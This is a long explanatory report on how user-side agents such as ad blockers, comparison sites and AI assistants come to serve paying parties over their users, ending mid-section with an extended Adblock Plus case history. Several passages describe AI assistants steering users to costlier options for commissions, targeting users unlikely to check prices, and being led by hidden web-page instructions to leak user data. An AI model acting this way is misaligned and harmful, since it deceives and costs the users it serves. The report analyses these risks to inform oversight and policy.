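# How user-side AI agents get captured by the parties they filter

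## What is a user-side agent, and when is it captured?

A user-side agent is software that selects, blocks, ranks or buys on behalf of its user. Examples include ad blockers, web browsers, price-comparison sites and AI assistants. Each stands between its user and companies that want the user's money or attention, so those companies have good reason to try to influence what it does.

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for a flight from Chicago to Denver next Friday, and two flights would do. One costs $140. The other costs $260, and its airline pays the company behind the assistant a 10 per cent commission on every ticket. If the assistant recommends the more expensive flight and the traveller buys it, the company earns $26 and the traveller is $120 worse off. The traveller may well never find out, because the assistant showed only one flight. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues,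 2026) describes an experiment built around a similar case.

### The three parties

A user-side agent involves two parties besides the user. The provider is the company or group that runs the agent and receives the income from it. The filtered party is a seller, advertiser or platform whose access to the user the agent controls. Older kinds of software have the same structure.

| User-side agent | What it does for the user | Provider | Filtered parties |
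|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blocker | Removes advertisements and trackers from web pages | A software company or a volunteer project | Advertisers, advertising networks, publishers |
| Browser | Fetches and displays pages, limits tracking, passes searches to a search engine | A technology company or a non-profit | Websites, search engines |
| Comparison site | Ranks offers for insurance, energy or hotels | The company that runs the site | Insurers, energy suppliers, hotels |
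| AI assistant | Answers questions, recommends products, sometimes buys them | An AI company or a retailer | Sellers, advertisers, publishers, platforms |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards, has long called software in this position a "user agent". W3C (1998) defined the term as a program that acts on a user's behalf, and listed content filtering, the main job of an ad blocker, as one of its purposes. The current draft definition, in W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), covers browsers, search engines, voice assistants and generative AI systems that summarise websites or act on them for a user. Under the draft, a user agent must put its user's interests above those of its implementer and any other party. The document is not binding, and whether user agents meet this standard is an empirical question.

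Comparison sites are the hardest of the four to place. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish representatives, who act for one side as a lawyer does, from go-betweens, who move between the sides as a matchmaker does. A comparison site that has contracts with insurers looks much like a go-between, and its owner could fairly say that it never agreed to represent anyone. But people rely on the site for a ranking of what is best for them, and the site offers one, so this report counts it as a user-side agent, whatever its legal position. AI assistants are easier to place. Sally Hubbard argues in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that most people assume AI agents work for them.

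An assistant's provider has its own interests. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes how these differ from the interests of publishers and users when an assistant reads web pages that carry advertising. Publishers want the assistant to pass their advertisements on, while users prefer an answer without them. The provider earns nothing from another company's advertisements and has its own revenue plans. It may therefore side with its users against publishers when doing so costs it nothing, but against its users when someone pays it.

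### Inside an AI assistant

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The model writes a reply by repeating that prediction, adding one small piece of text at a time. Further training makes it able to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The provider normally places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of standing instructions to the model that applies to every conversation and that users do not ordinarily see. It might set the assistant's tone, list topics to avoid, or instruct the model to favour certain airlines, which is how Wu and colleagues set up their conflict of interest. The provider can add such an instruction, and delete it the next day, without re-engineering the model.

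A language model on its own produces only text. To look up fares or book a seat, it needs a tool server, an outside service that an AI agent calls for data or actions. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard created by Anthropic. An MCP server runs on the user's device or on the internet. It offers the model actions such as searching or modifying a record, data such as files and documents, and ready-made prompts for particular tasks.

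When a traveller asks for a flight to Denver, the provider's software combines the message with the system prompt. The model reads both and calls a flight-search tool. The tool server returns a list of flights, which the model reads as more text. The model then recommends a flight or calls a second tool that pays for the ticket. A commission can influence the model through the system prompt, and an airline's sales copy can arrive with the list of flights. MCP does not govern either. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that current protocols settle how agents connect to tools but create no obligation of loyalty to the user.

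### What changes when software acts for the user

An agent can carry out a multi-step task using stored payment details and memory of earlier sessions, whereas a chatbot built on the same language model returns text and waits. Amazon's "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, describes the move to agents as a change "from using tools to delegating outcomes".

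Delegation removes a check that users of older agents had almost without noticing, which was that they could see some of what the agent got wrong. If an ad blocker lets an advertisement through, the user sees it, and if a comparison site puts a poor offer first, a suspicious user can scroll down to the others. A booking agent may show the user only the finished booking. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that books a more expensive hotel affiliated with its provider without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones, which leaves the guest with no particular reason to complain. Kapoor and colleagues add that people can currently bypass an intermediary with some effort, for instance by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host, but will have fewer such chances as agents take over everyday transactions.

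To be useful, an agent may need its user's logins, financial records, health information and past messages. By combining them, it can infer things the user never disclosed, such as money trouble or cognitive decline. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with ordinary targeted advertising, which uses statistical patterns across huge populations and barely influences any one person. Because an agent would use detailed knowledge of a single user, they expect manipulation to become much more acute. This is a forecast, made in 2025 from an argument about incentives. But the information an agent uses to find the right flight already indicates how much its user would be willing to pay.

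### Capture and its neighbours

An agent is captured when its behaviour shifts lastingly towards the interests of the parties it filters and against those of its user. Steering is a single act of this kind, in which the agent recommends or chooses an option that is worse for the user because it is better for the provider. For example, an agent that once recommends a more expensive flight to Denver because the airline earns more from it is steering, and it is captured if it develops a lasting tendency to do so.

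The term "capture" comes from the study of government. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve it for regulation that turns "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. When an industry benefits from a rule, observers conclude that the industry must have brought it about, though a mistake or a coincidence would explain the facts equally well. Carpenter and Moss think anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry did something that could have caused an appreciable part of the move.

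These demands carry over to software quite well. The user's interest is usually easier to state than the public's. The traveller asked for a flight to Denver on Friday and would, other things equal, prefer to keep the $120, though the more expensive flight may be the only one that lands before a meeting. The shift is the move from cheaper to more expensive flights across many travellers, and the suspected cause is the commission.

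The analogy is weaker when it comes to intent. An airline might pay every travel seller the same standard commission without trying to buy a better position, and a ranking program that the provider has tuned for revenue might still put that airline first. The traveller loses as much as if the airline had intended it. So for user-side agents, it makes sense to ask what caused the shift in ranking, whatever the airline's motives.

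Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or entirely replaced. An ad blocker that admits a few paying advertisers and stops the rest is probably weakly captured, since its users still see fewer ads than they would without it. If an assistant regularly leaves its users worse off than if they had searched on their own, the capture is strong, and they should switch it off.

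The commission proves that there is a conflict of interest, but not that the assistant has been captured. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. By that definition, the traveller's assistant has a conflict of interest from the day its provider signs with the airline, but it isn't captured unless its recommendations change.

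Users also get bad results for reasons unrelated to who pays. A language model can invent a fare or misread a date. The CMA lists such errors separately from the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", and notes that faithful agents make them too. These errors should affect paying and non-paying airlines about equally, whereas capture benefits the airlines that pay.

Fraud by outsiders is also different from capture. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it leaks the user's data. Such an attacker is a thief, not a filtered party seeking a sale, and the provider is a victim along with the user. The distinction is not always clear, because an ordinary seller can use much the same technique to win a better ranking. That counts as capture if the effect persists.

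Finally, W3C allows that a user agent can be loyal while collecting payment, provided the payment is fair and the user agreed to it in advance. Advertising in return for a free or cheap service can meet those conditions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may show advertisements below its responses to eligible users on the Free and Go plans. A user who sees a labelled advertisement under an answer knows roughly what they are accepting in return for the service, but they have not agreed to let the advertiser influence the answer itself. W3C similarly says that a browser is not acting honestly if it persuades people to hand over account information and then quietly uses it for advertising, even though they agreed to hand it over.

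### The test

One question sorts most of these cases: would the agent have done the same had the payment been absent?

Suppose an assistant earns a commission from an airline and recommends the airline's $260 flight to Denver over a $140 one. If the assistant would still recommend the $260 flight without the commission, because it arrives before the meeting or because the model has misread the fare, the assistant is not captured. If it would recommend the $140 flight instead, the commission caused the original recommendation, and the assistant is captured. A labelled advertisement would also disappear without the advertiser's money, but the answer above it should stay the same.

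Asking what an agent would have recommended if its provider had nothing to gain also gives a baseline for agents that were never loyal. Such agents can still count as captured, even though "shift" suggests an earlier period of loyalty. A provider may sign its commission deals before launch, or it may sell its own goods. In the second case, the provider is also the filtered party, and the "payment" is its profit on a sale.

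A change in an agent's answers counts as capture only if it lasts and leaves users worse off. If two flights are identical in price and every other respect, a commission that breaks the tie leaves the traveller no worse off. One comparison is also not enough to establish capture, because a language model can give different answers to the same request for no commercial reason.

A satisfactory result doesn't show that an agent is free of capture. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of a hypothetical man named Bob, who asks an agent for the best dishwasher within his budget and gets one from whichever manufacturer pays the highest commission. The dishwasher may work well, but Bob can't tell from it which one he would otherwise have bought.

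### Five routes to capture

Filtered parties can bend an agent in five main ways.

- Through a paid exception, or whitelisting, an advertiser pays the provider to exempt it from a filter that would otherwise block it.
- Through a paid default, a company pays to be the option that applies when the user chooses nothing, such as the search engine in a new browser.
- Through a commission, a seller pays the provider when a user buys, or sometimes merely clicks.
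- Through content written to sway the agent, a seller words its product pages or tool descriptions so that the software ranks it higher.
- Through control of access, a platform shuts the agent out, or lets it in only on the platform's terms.

A seller can influence an agent by rewriting its pages, and a platform can do so by blocking the agent's access, without paying the agent's provider. In these cases, the test for capture is whether the agent would have done the same thing if the page had been written plainly or the platform had allowed access.

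## When does it pay an agent to steer its user?

A commission changes what an assistant recommends only if the provider lets it. The provider has to weigh the extra income against the money it could lose if users notice and leave. The people who run it may also not want to sell users worse flights.

### A simple condition

The condition below is this report's own illustration, and is much simpler than the economic models that follow it. A provider steers when

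> commission gap > (detection rate × loss if noticed) + (weight on the user × harm to the user)

The commission gap is the extra money the provider earns when the user takes the option that pays the provider more. The detection rate is the chance that someone notices an act of steering. The loss if noticed is mostly the future income the provider gives up when the user leaves. The weight on the user is how much the provider values a dollar of the user's money relative to a dollar of its own. At a weight of 0 the provider doesn't care about the user's money, and at 1 it values both equally.

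Suppose option A is worth 10 to the user and option B is worth 8, but the agent's provider earns 4 more in commission on B. Losing a user costs the provider 30, and users notice the steering and leave one time in ten, so the provider expects to lose 3 by recommending B. If it gives no weight to the user's interests, it will recommend B, gaining 1 on average and leaving the user 2 worse off.

| Case | Commission gap | Detection rate × loss | Weight × harm | Does the provider steer? |
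|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 0 × 2 = 0 | Yes, 4 is more than 3 |
| Equal commissions | 0 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 0 × 2 = 0 | No, 0 is less than 3 |
| Detection rate of 20% | 4 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 0 × 2 = 0 | No, 4 is less than 6 |
| Weight of 1 on the user | 4 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | No, 4 is less than 5 |

Any one of the three changes is enough to remove the agent's incentive to steer. Whether commissions are equal depends on how the provider earns its revenue, the detection rate depends on audits, and the weight the provider gives to the user's interests depends largely on who owns the provider and what they want from it.

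The same calculation applies to the flight to Denver, where the commission was $26 and the harm to the traveller was $120. If the traveller never notices, the provider needs to give that harm a weight of only about 0.22 to recommend the cheaper flight. If the provider gives it no weight and travellers notice one time in twenty, the risk of losing a traveller deters steering only if that traveller's future business is worth more than $520.

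B's seller can defeat the last two remedies in the table by paying more. If it raises its payment so that the gap is 7, the provider steers again, whether the detection rate is 20 per cent or the weight is 1. Sellers decide what to pay knowing that the amount affects the recommendation.

### How sellers set the gap

Economists studied this problem in salesmen, brokers and doctors before AI assistants existed. The bleakest result comes from *Paying for prominence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011). In its model, several suppliers sell an identical product through one salesman, and each supplier sets a retail price and a commission. Savvy buyers find the lowest price themselves, while credulous buyers follow the salesman's recommendation, as *Economic Models of Consumer Protection Policies* (Armstrong, 2011) summarises the set-up.

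The salesman recommends the product with the highest commission. That product is also the most expensive, because a supplier with a high price earns more on each extra sale and can afford to pay more for it. Competition for the recommendation also raises every supplier's cost of making a sale, so savvy buyers pay more too. Buyers would do better with no salesman, even if the credulous ones then chose a supplier at random. They would also do better paying the salesman directly, provided the fee was no higher than the old commissions.

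The salesman in this model has nothing to lose by giving bad advice. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, give their adviser a reason to be careful. Two firms, A and B, sell different products, and only the adviser has information about which one suits the customer. The adviser thinks that A is the better match with probability q, earns a commission of f_A or f_B on a sale, and values a suitable sale over an unsuitable one by an amount w. This w can represent a fine, the loss of a licence or reputation, or real concern for the customer, so it combines the two terms on the right of the simple condition. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

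> q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / (2w)

When commissions are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If A pays 2 more and w is 10, the threshold falls to 0.4, so the adviser will recommend A even when B has a 60 per cent chance of being the better match. If A still pays 2 more but w is only 4, the threshold falls to 0.25.

When two firms have the same costs, they have the same incentive to bid for the adviser's recommendation. They therefore offer equal commissions, and the advice is unbiased however little the adviser cares about the customer. An adviser who cares less earns more, because commissions sway them more and both firms raise their offers.

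Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, find a similar balance between sellers. Their intermediary ranks products by expected commission, which is the commission multiplied by the chance that the user will buy. In equilibrium, sellers offer the same commission and charge the same price, so the top-ranked product is the best match. But commissions and prices are both higher than they would be without steering, and users benefit from the intermediary only if searching on their own would be difficult enough. Adding sellers raises prices instead of lowering them as competition normally does, because sellers compete for the recommendation by offering larger commissions.

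The test in the previous section would miss this harm. If every seller in Teh and Wright's model stopped paying commissions, the intermediary would still recommend the same product, but the product would be cheaper. Because the recommendation would not change, it is not steering in this report's sense.

House sales in the United States may work in a similar way. A buyer's agent is a human user-side agent, and in the period studied the seller's listing stated what commission that agent would get. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (2018) covers 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011 and shows that these commission rates were largely uniform. Homes listed with a lower rate were 5 per cent less likely to sell. Those homes may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if agents steered buyers away from them and most sellers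 paid the going rate to avoid that.

### When commissions help

A seller needs a high profit margin to pay a large commission, and that margin can come from a high price or low costs. In Armstrong and Zhou's model, it comes from a high price. When it comes from low costs, a commission can do some good.

Inderst and Ottaviani show that commissions can make advice more efficient when firm A produces more cheaply than firm B. Suppose a suitable product is worth 4 more to the customer than an unsuitable one, and A costs 1 less to supply. When the adviser is almost undecided, recommending A saves resources and adds little risk of a bad match. By their formula, it is most efficient to recommend A whenever the probability that it suits the customer is above 0.375, instead of one half. The adviser has no direct reason to care about the firms' costs, but A can afford a higher commission, which moves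 the recommendation in the right direction. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani likewise says that competition between suppliers through commissions "adds efficiency".

However, efficiency here means the total gain to everyone, and in this model customers get none of it. The firms set prices equal to what customers expect the recommended product to be worth, so any saving goes to the firms and the adviser. The customers also understand how commissions influence advice and trust it less accordingly, whereas users who took an assistant's recommendation at face value would pay too much.

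In *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), de Cornière and Taylor give conditions under which users gain from bias. In their model, the outcome depends on whether the payoffs of sellers and users are congruent or conflicting, which roughly means whether a seller earns more from each customer by offering a better deal or a worse one. When payoffs are congruent, the favoured seller invests more than its rival, and users can be better off than with no bias. For example, a hotel that can count on an assistant's recommendations might find it worthwhile to refurbish its rooms. When payoffs conflict, the favoured seller charges higher prices and the bias harms users.

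Quality matters in a similar way in *Prominence and consumer search*, where Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou study what happens when all consumers look at one firm first. If firms differ in quality, the best firm has the most to gain from being first, and consumers are better off when it is. If firms don't differ systematically in quality, making one prominent typically leaves consumers worse off overall, even though that firm charges less than its rivals.

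Whether a commission helps depends a good deal on the product. Two economy seats from Chicago to Denver are nearly identical, so an airline can help the traveller mainly by charging less, which is the conflicting case. The favourable results are more likely to apply to laptops or health insurance, where fit and quality vary more.

Disclosing commissions is an obvious remedy for steering, but in Inderst and Ottaviani's model it does not always improve efficiency. Disclosure lowers commissions because customers trust a recommendation less when they see that the firm pays a higher commission for it, so the firm has to cut its price. But it lowers the lower-cost producer's commission the most. Disclosure therefore improves efficiency when the adviser cares little about whether the product suits the customer, and reduces it when the adviser cares a lot. An AI assistant whose steering is rarely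 detected is probably closer to the adviser who cares little, which favours disclosure.

Disclosure also has to be complete, and users have to know how to interpret it. Inderst and Ottaviani note that firms can pay advisers indirectly, such as through research fees or training courses at expensive resorts. Two firms with the same stated commission rate may therefore pay an adviser different amounts.

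Evidence on narrowing the gap in commissions between products is mixed. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, examined two policy changes that reduced this gap in a highly regulated retirement market. Some patterns in customers' choices were consistent with biased advice, but others were harder to explain.

### Steering without a favourite seller

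An agent can also profit by wasting its user's time. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007; final version 2011) models an intermediary that earns money whenever a user visits either of two stores. Each user prefers one of the stores and can visit only one at a time, and every visit takes some effort. The intermediary knows which store each user would prefer and chooses how often to send people there first. If it sends some users to the wrong store first, they make two visits instead of one and it earns more. Supermarkets do something similar when they put bread and milk at the back.

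Users anticipate diversion, and those who find searching most burdensome stay away. The intermediary therefore has to balance the number of visitors against the revenue from each. Diversion may benefit users in one respect, by pushing stores to lower their prices. Charging users a fee reduces the incentive to divert them but does not generally remove it. Hagiu and Jullien, in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, likewise find that platforms that charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert them than platforms that don't.

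A seller's own assistant can give bad advice even when no commission is involved. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) studies a monopolist that makes personalised recommendations to buy its own product, and gives conditions under which the monopolist recommends purchases that reduce welfare. In such cases, the incentive to steer comes from the difference between what the seller earns from a sale and from no sale, and the honest advice would be to buy nothing. Inderst and Ottaviani mostly leave this possibility out, since their adviser always prefers some sale to none.

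### Does competition between agents cure steering?

Competition might keep every provider honest, because users can leave an assistant that recommends overpriced flights and move to another. In the simple condition, rivals increase the loss if steering is noticed, because a user with several good alternatives will leave, whereas a user with none may complain and stay.

But the agent's expected loss is proportional to the detection rate. With a commission gap of 4 and a detection rate of 10 per cent, a lost user has to be worth more than 40 to deter steering. At 1 per cent, the user has to be worth more than 400. If nobody ever notices the steering, competition can't deter it.

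Competition can also make each user less valuable. If a price war halves the value of a user from 30 to 15, the expected loss from steering at a detection rate of 10 per cent falls from 3 to 1.5, so steering becomes more attractive. Inderst and Ottaviani describe a similar effect in a version of their model where an adviser loses the licence after an unsuitable sale. The prospect of future commissions keeps the adviser careful, but less so when the adviser expects competition to intensify. They point to the UK pension market, which opened up at the end of the 1980s. Commissions rose, and allegations of serious misselling followed in the 1990s, though Inderst and Ottaviani acknowledge that many other factors were at work. Their model also assumes that every unsuitable sale becomes public, whereas much of the bad advice given in private conversations with an AI assistant does not.

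Price competition rewards steering when users can see what an assistant costs but not that it steers them. In the starting case, the provider makes 1 from each act of steering after allowing for the users it expects to lose. It could pass this on through a lower subscription price. Users would notice the saving of 1 but not the loss of 2, and a loyal assistant that charged the full price would lose customers to the cheaper one.

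Sometimes users can't see what an agent costs. Edelman's *Price Coherence* gives the example of online travel agents such as Expedia, which charge airlines about $3 per flight segment, or roughly $12 for a typical connecting round trip within the United States. When the fare is the same on the airline's own site, travellers have good reason to use the travel agent, which already has their details on file. Few would willingly pay $12 for this convenience, but they save nothing by booking elsewhere, so a travel agent would not win customers by charging airlines less.

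Competition between sellers works better when more users can judge what they are getting. In an extension of their model, Teh and Wright suppose that some users know all the prices and how well each product suits them. Commissions and prices fall as the share of these informed users rises. In the simplest version, adding sellers raises prices if fewer than half of users are informed and lowers them if more than half are. The model has only one intermediary, so it doesn't cover competition between intermediaries.

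Informed users protect everyone else here because neither the sellers nor the intermediary can tell who is informed. An AI assistant may be able to tell, since it may have a record of its user's earlier searches and purchases. It could then recommend the best flight to people who usually check and a more expensive one to people who don't.

For competition to protect users, they must also be able to switch agents. Changing search engines takes a few seconds, but someone who changes AI agents may have to give the new one access to their accounts and payment details, and may lose what the old one had learned about them. A user who suspects mild steering might reasonably put up with it. If switching is easy, competition is likely to work well for purchases that people can quickly check themselves, such as a standard air fare. It offers much less protection when an agent chooses among complicated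 products and shows its user only the result.

### How steering can grow gradually

The models above describe settled markets, where everyone has already worked out what to pay and what to recommend. They do not follow a provider over several years, but they suggest why an agent that starts out loyal might gradually become less so.

One reason steering can become profitable is that rival sellers push up each other's commissions. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a firm gains more from raising its commission when it expects its rival to pay more. If sellers respond to one another over months or years, their offers to an assistant's provider may grow from trivial to tempting without the provider asking for any of them. A provider that turned down a gap of 2 in its first year might face a gap of 4 in its third.

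Accepting commissions also changes the provider's own organisation. The provider is likely to hire people to manage relationships with sellers, and it may judge them by the revenue they bring in. They will tend to propose small changes, such as moving a paying airline up one place when two flights are closely matched. Each change is hard to detect because it affects few answers, and the next change starts from the new ranking, so the assistant can end up working against its users without anyone deciding that it should.

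The provider's costs can grow to match its income. Suppose it earns 100 a year from subscriptions and spends 90. It then starts taking 40 a year in commissions and, over time, expands until it spends 130. Its annual profit is still 10. In the first year, it could have refused the commissions and stayed profitable. If it gives them up now, it will lose 30 a year unless it cuts nearly a quarter of its spending, which probably means dismissing staff.

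## What happened when ad blockers sold exceptions?

Adblock Plus is a free browser extension that removes ads from web pages. Since 2011 it has let some ads through, and the largest advertisers pay its provider, the German company Eyeo, for this exception. It is an unusually well-documented case of a user-side agent that takes money from the parties it filters, with a record of fifteen years of lawsuits, rule changes and outside audits.

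The developer Wladimir Palant rewrote Adblock Plus in 2006 and released it for free. In May 2011 he published criteria for advertisements that users would not find annoying, and that August he and Till Faida founded Eyeo to make the project "more sustainable". By the end of the year they had released version 2.0, with a programme named Acceptable Ads turned on by default. *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* (Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) recounts this history and examines 988 versions of the exception list.

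### How an exception works

Adblock Plus works from filter lists, which are text files of rules. A blocking rule might cancel every request to an advertising company's servers, and an exception rule overrides it. New users start with EasyList, which holds tens of thousands of blocking rules and is also used by other ad blockers, and a second list of Eyeo's exceptions. On Reddit in 2015, for example, EasyList had rules against a banner beside the page and a sponsored link at the top, but Adblock Plus users saw both because Reddit had joined Acceptable Ads.

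The joining process starts when either the publisher or Eyeo contacts the other. Eyeo checks the advertisements against its criteria, and the two sign a private agreement, which may include a fee. Eyeo then adds the exception to the list, which lets the advertisements through, and only afterwards invites users to comment on a public forum.

The criteria in force in 2015 barred animation, sound, "attention-grabbing" images, and banners that forced readers to scroll down to the content. They also required a clear label and kept advertisements out of the middle of a text. The current version, the Acceptable Ads Committee's *The Acceptable Ads Standard*, also caps the total area of advertisements. On a desktop page, they can fill at most 15 per cent of what is visible when the page loads, and 25 per cent further down. Both versions cover the size, position and appearance of advertisements, but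 not whether they are true.

Users can switch the exceptions off in the settings. But the Munich appeal court noted in a judgment on Adblock Plus that the exception list comes preset on installation, so a user who wants no advertising has to know that the setting exists (OLG München, 2017). The programme had 350 million users by 2024, up from 250 million in late 2020 (AdExchanger, 2024). Eyeo has since put the number at 400 million and describes them as users who "consent" to Acceptable Ads, though that presumably includes everyone who never found the setting.

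### What an exception costs

Eyeo charges only large participants, and about 90 per cent of all participants pay nothing. Williams (2016), in *Acceptable Ads explained*, a post on the company's blog, put the threshold at 10 million extra ad impressions (single displays of an advertisement) a month. Eyeo takes a percentage of the extra revenue that the exception brings to participants above this threshold. The contracts are confidential, but *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) gives 30 per cent as the typical rate for large publishers.

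Williams illustrates the threshold with a site that has 200 million ad impressions a month and loses 5 per cent of them to ad blockers. An exception recovers those 10 million impressions. At an assumed price of $2 per thousand, the site gains $20,000 a month. A 30 per cent fee takes $6,000 of that, leaving the site $14,000.

Now suppose ad blocking spreads until the site loses 10 per cent of its impressions. The exception is then worth $40,000 and the fee rises to $12,000, though Eyeo does nothing more for the site than before. Eyeo therefore gains when more people install its blocker. It also has reason to block non-payers well, because no site would pay for an exception if its ads got through anyway. But Eyeo earns no fee from users who switch the exceptions off, just as it earns none from those who uninstall the extension, so it profits most from users who install Adblock Plus and leave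 the default settings alone.

Email providers had already tried selling exceptions to their filters. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo adopted a scheme from Goodmail that let approved bulk senders pay a small fee per message to bypass spam filters. Campaigners attacked it as a tax on email, and Goodmail closed in 2011. It probably fared worse than Acceptable Ads partly because most legitimate email reached the inbox anyway, so the exception was worth little, whereas Adblock Plus blocks most advertising unless Eyeo has made an exception for it.

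### What the list let through

Eyeo's list grew from 9 exception rules in 2011 to 5,936 in April 2015. The largest increase came in June 2013, when Eyeo added 1,262 rules for advertisements on Google's search pages. Eyeo confirmed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon paid for their exceptions but did not disclose the amounts.

Walls and colleagues had a browser with Adblock Plus visit the 5,000 most popular websites, and at least one exception rule applied on 59 per cent of them. That figure counts every kind of exception, so it does not measure how many sites showed advertisements to Adblock Plus users. The most common rule, which applied on 1,559 sites, allowed conversion tracking, which advertisers use to check whether an advertisement led to a purchase. This tracking puts nothing on the screen, but it matters to anyone who installed the blocker for privacy. Other rules matched content that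 EasyList would not have blocked anyway.

The list also allowed advertisements on at least 2,676,165 parked domains. These are registered web addresses with no real site, often misspellings of popular ones, and their owners typically fill them with advertising links. The exception seems to help only the owners, since these pages have no journalism for the advertisements to fund. The first parking company on the list was Sedo, which joined before the programme launched and accounted for over a million of the domains. Sedo's founder, Tim Schumacher, was also Eyeo's chief investor and had helped to develop Acceptable Ads. This doesn't prove that Sedo got special treatment, since three competing parking services were also on the list, but users would want to know about the connection. The current standard still has a special rule for parking pages, which allows text advertisements of any size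 in any position.

Walls and colleagues also found that Eyeo had added groups of exceptions 61 times without posting them on its forum. Many were for large companies, such as Walmart and Time Warner Cable. One allowed Google's search advertisements on nearly every website.

The researchers then showed 305 people ads that the list allowed on eight sites and asked whether the ads met Eyeo's criteria. Opinions varied widely, except about the grids of sponsored links on ViralNova, a viral-content site. Almost 90 per cent of respondents said these were not clearly distinct from the site's articles, although the criteria required them to be.

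### From blocking advertisements to selling them

Eyeo's business has since moved closer to the advertisers. In October 2015 AdBlock, the second most popular ad blocker, announced that it had been sold to an unnamed buyer and was joining Acceptable Ads. The Register (2015) suspected that the buyer was Adblock Plus. In *Teaming up for new products* (2021), Eyeo announced the acquisition of AdBlock's maker, which put two of the most popular ad blockers under one owner with one exception list.

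In November 2022 Eyeo bought Blockthrough, a company that helps publishers recover revenue lost to ad blocking (Eyeo, 2022). Eyeo already ran an exchange, an automated market for advertising space, and soon merged it with Blockthrough. Eyeo's new chief executive, Frank Einecke, had come from Google. In AdExchanger's *Eyeo, Owner Of Adblock Plus, Is Acquiring Blockthrough*, he said that "we're actually not in the ad blocking industry" and described plans for a sales team to work with publishers. This resembles the organisational drift described in the previous section, where a provider that takes commissions hires people to increase them.

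It is unclear how much Eyeo earns from this. In 2015 it refused to tell The Register its revenue or who paid it. Blockthrough said at the merger that the combined business handled well over 15 billion available impressions a month. If advertisers bought 15 billion impressions at $2 per thousand, publishers would earn $30 million a month, and Eyeo would receive some fraction of that.

In 2017 Eyeo formally handed responsibility for setting the criteria to the Acceptable Ads Committee. The committee has one group for users and digital-rights organisations, one for advertisers, publishers and advertising technology companies, and one for experts, including researchers and makers of user agents. Eyeo still enforces the criteria and collects the fees. Blockthrough's chief executive was president of the committee until July 2022, four months before Eyeo bought his company.

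Several rules have loosened under the Acceptable Ads Committee. In 2019 Eyeo still said that advertisements had to sit above, beside or below a page's main content. The current standard allows them within the content, up to 250 pixels high. It also permits animation in a banner that stays at the bottom of a phone screen, and lets one desktop advertisement replace itself every 30 seconds. The committee has surveyed users of ad blockers about new formats. But Eyeo was one of three organisations that carried out the committee's *Mobile Advertising Study* (2018), and it stood to earn more if users found more formats tolerable.

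### The publishers go to court

The German news publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo in 2014. It lost at first, but in June 2016 the appeal court in Cologne ruled that charging for exceptions was an "aggressive" commercial practice. The judges reasoned that Eyeo had enough users to shut advertisers out and make them pay for access. CMS (2018), the law firm that represented Eyeo, points out that no other German court took this view.

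Eyeo soon found a way around the ruling. Meyer (2016), in *Why the Big Enemy of Online Ads Is Launching Its Own Ad Platform*, reported that in September 2016 Eyeo launched a platform that placed approved advertisements on publishers' sites. Publishers kept 80 per cent of the revenue and paid Eyeo nothing directly. Eyeo and a partner took 30 per cent of the remaining 20, or 6 per cent of the total. On the $20,000 in the example above, that is $1,200 instead of $6,000. Eyeo's spokesman called it "frankly a little less than it used to be", but if the usual fee was 30 per cent, the new share was only a fifth of it. Google and Amazon continued to pay as before.

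In April 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the Cologne ruling. According to the IPKat's *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal* (2018), the court reasoned that users decide for themselves whether to install an ad blocker, so Eyeo interferes with publishers only indirectly, and that the software does not significantly impair a large publisher's freedom of choice.

Competition law gave publishers a better argument. In October 2019, in a case brought by other media companies, the same court held that Eyeo is dominant in the market for access to its own users if publishers have no other commercially viable way to reach them. It sent the case back to Munich. Henrich (2020) explains in *Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law* that a finding of dominance would require the judges there to weigh all the interests involved. Eyeo can charge for exceptions because it controls the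 only practical route to people who use its blocker.

Axel Springer has turned to copyright, arguing that an ad blocker unlawfully alters the code of its web pages. Two Hamburg courts rejected this argument. In *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) overturned the appeal decision and sent the case back for a new hearing. heise online's *Copyright* calls this a partial success for the publisher.

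All these plaintiffs were media companies, which complained that Adblock Plus blocks too much. None of these cases addressed the complaint a user would have, that it blocks too little.

### Eyeo's defence

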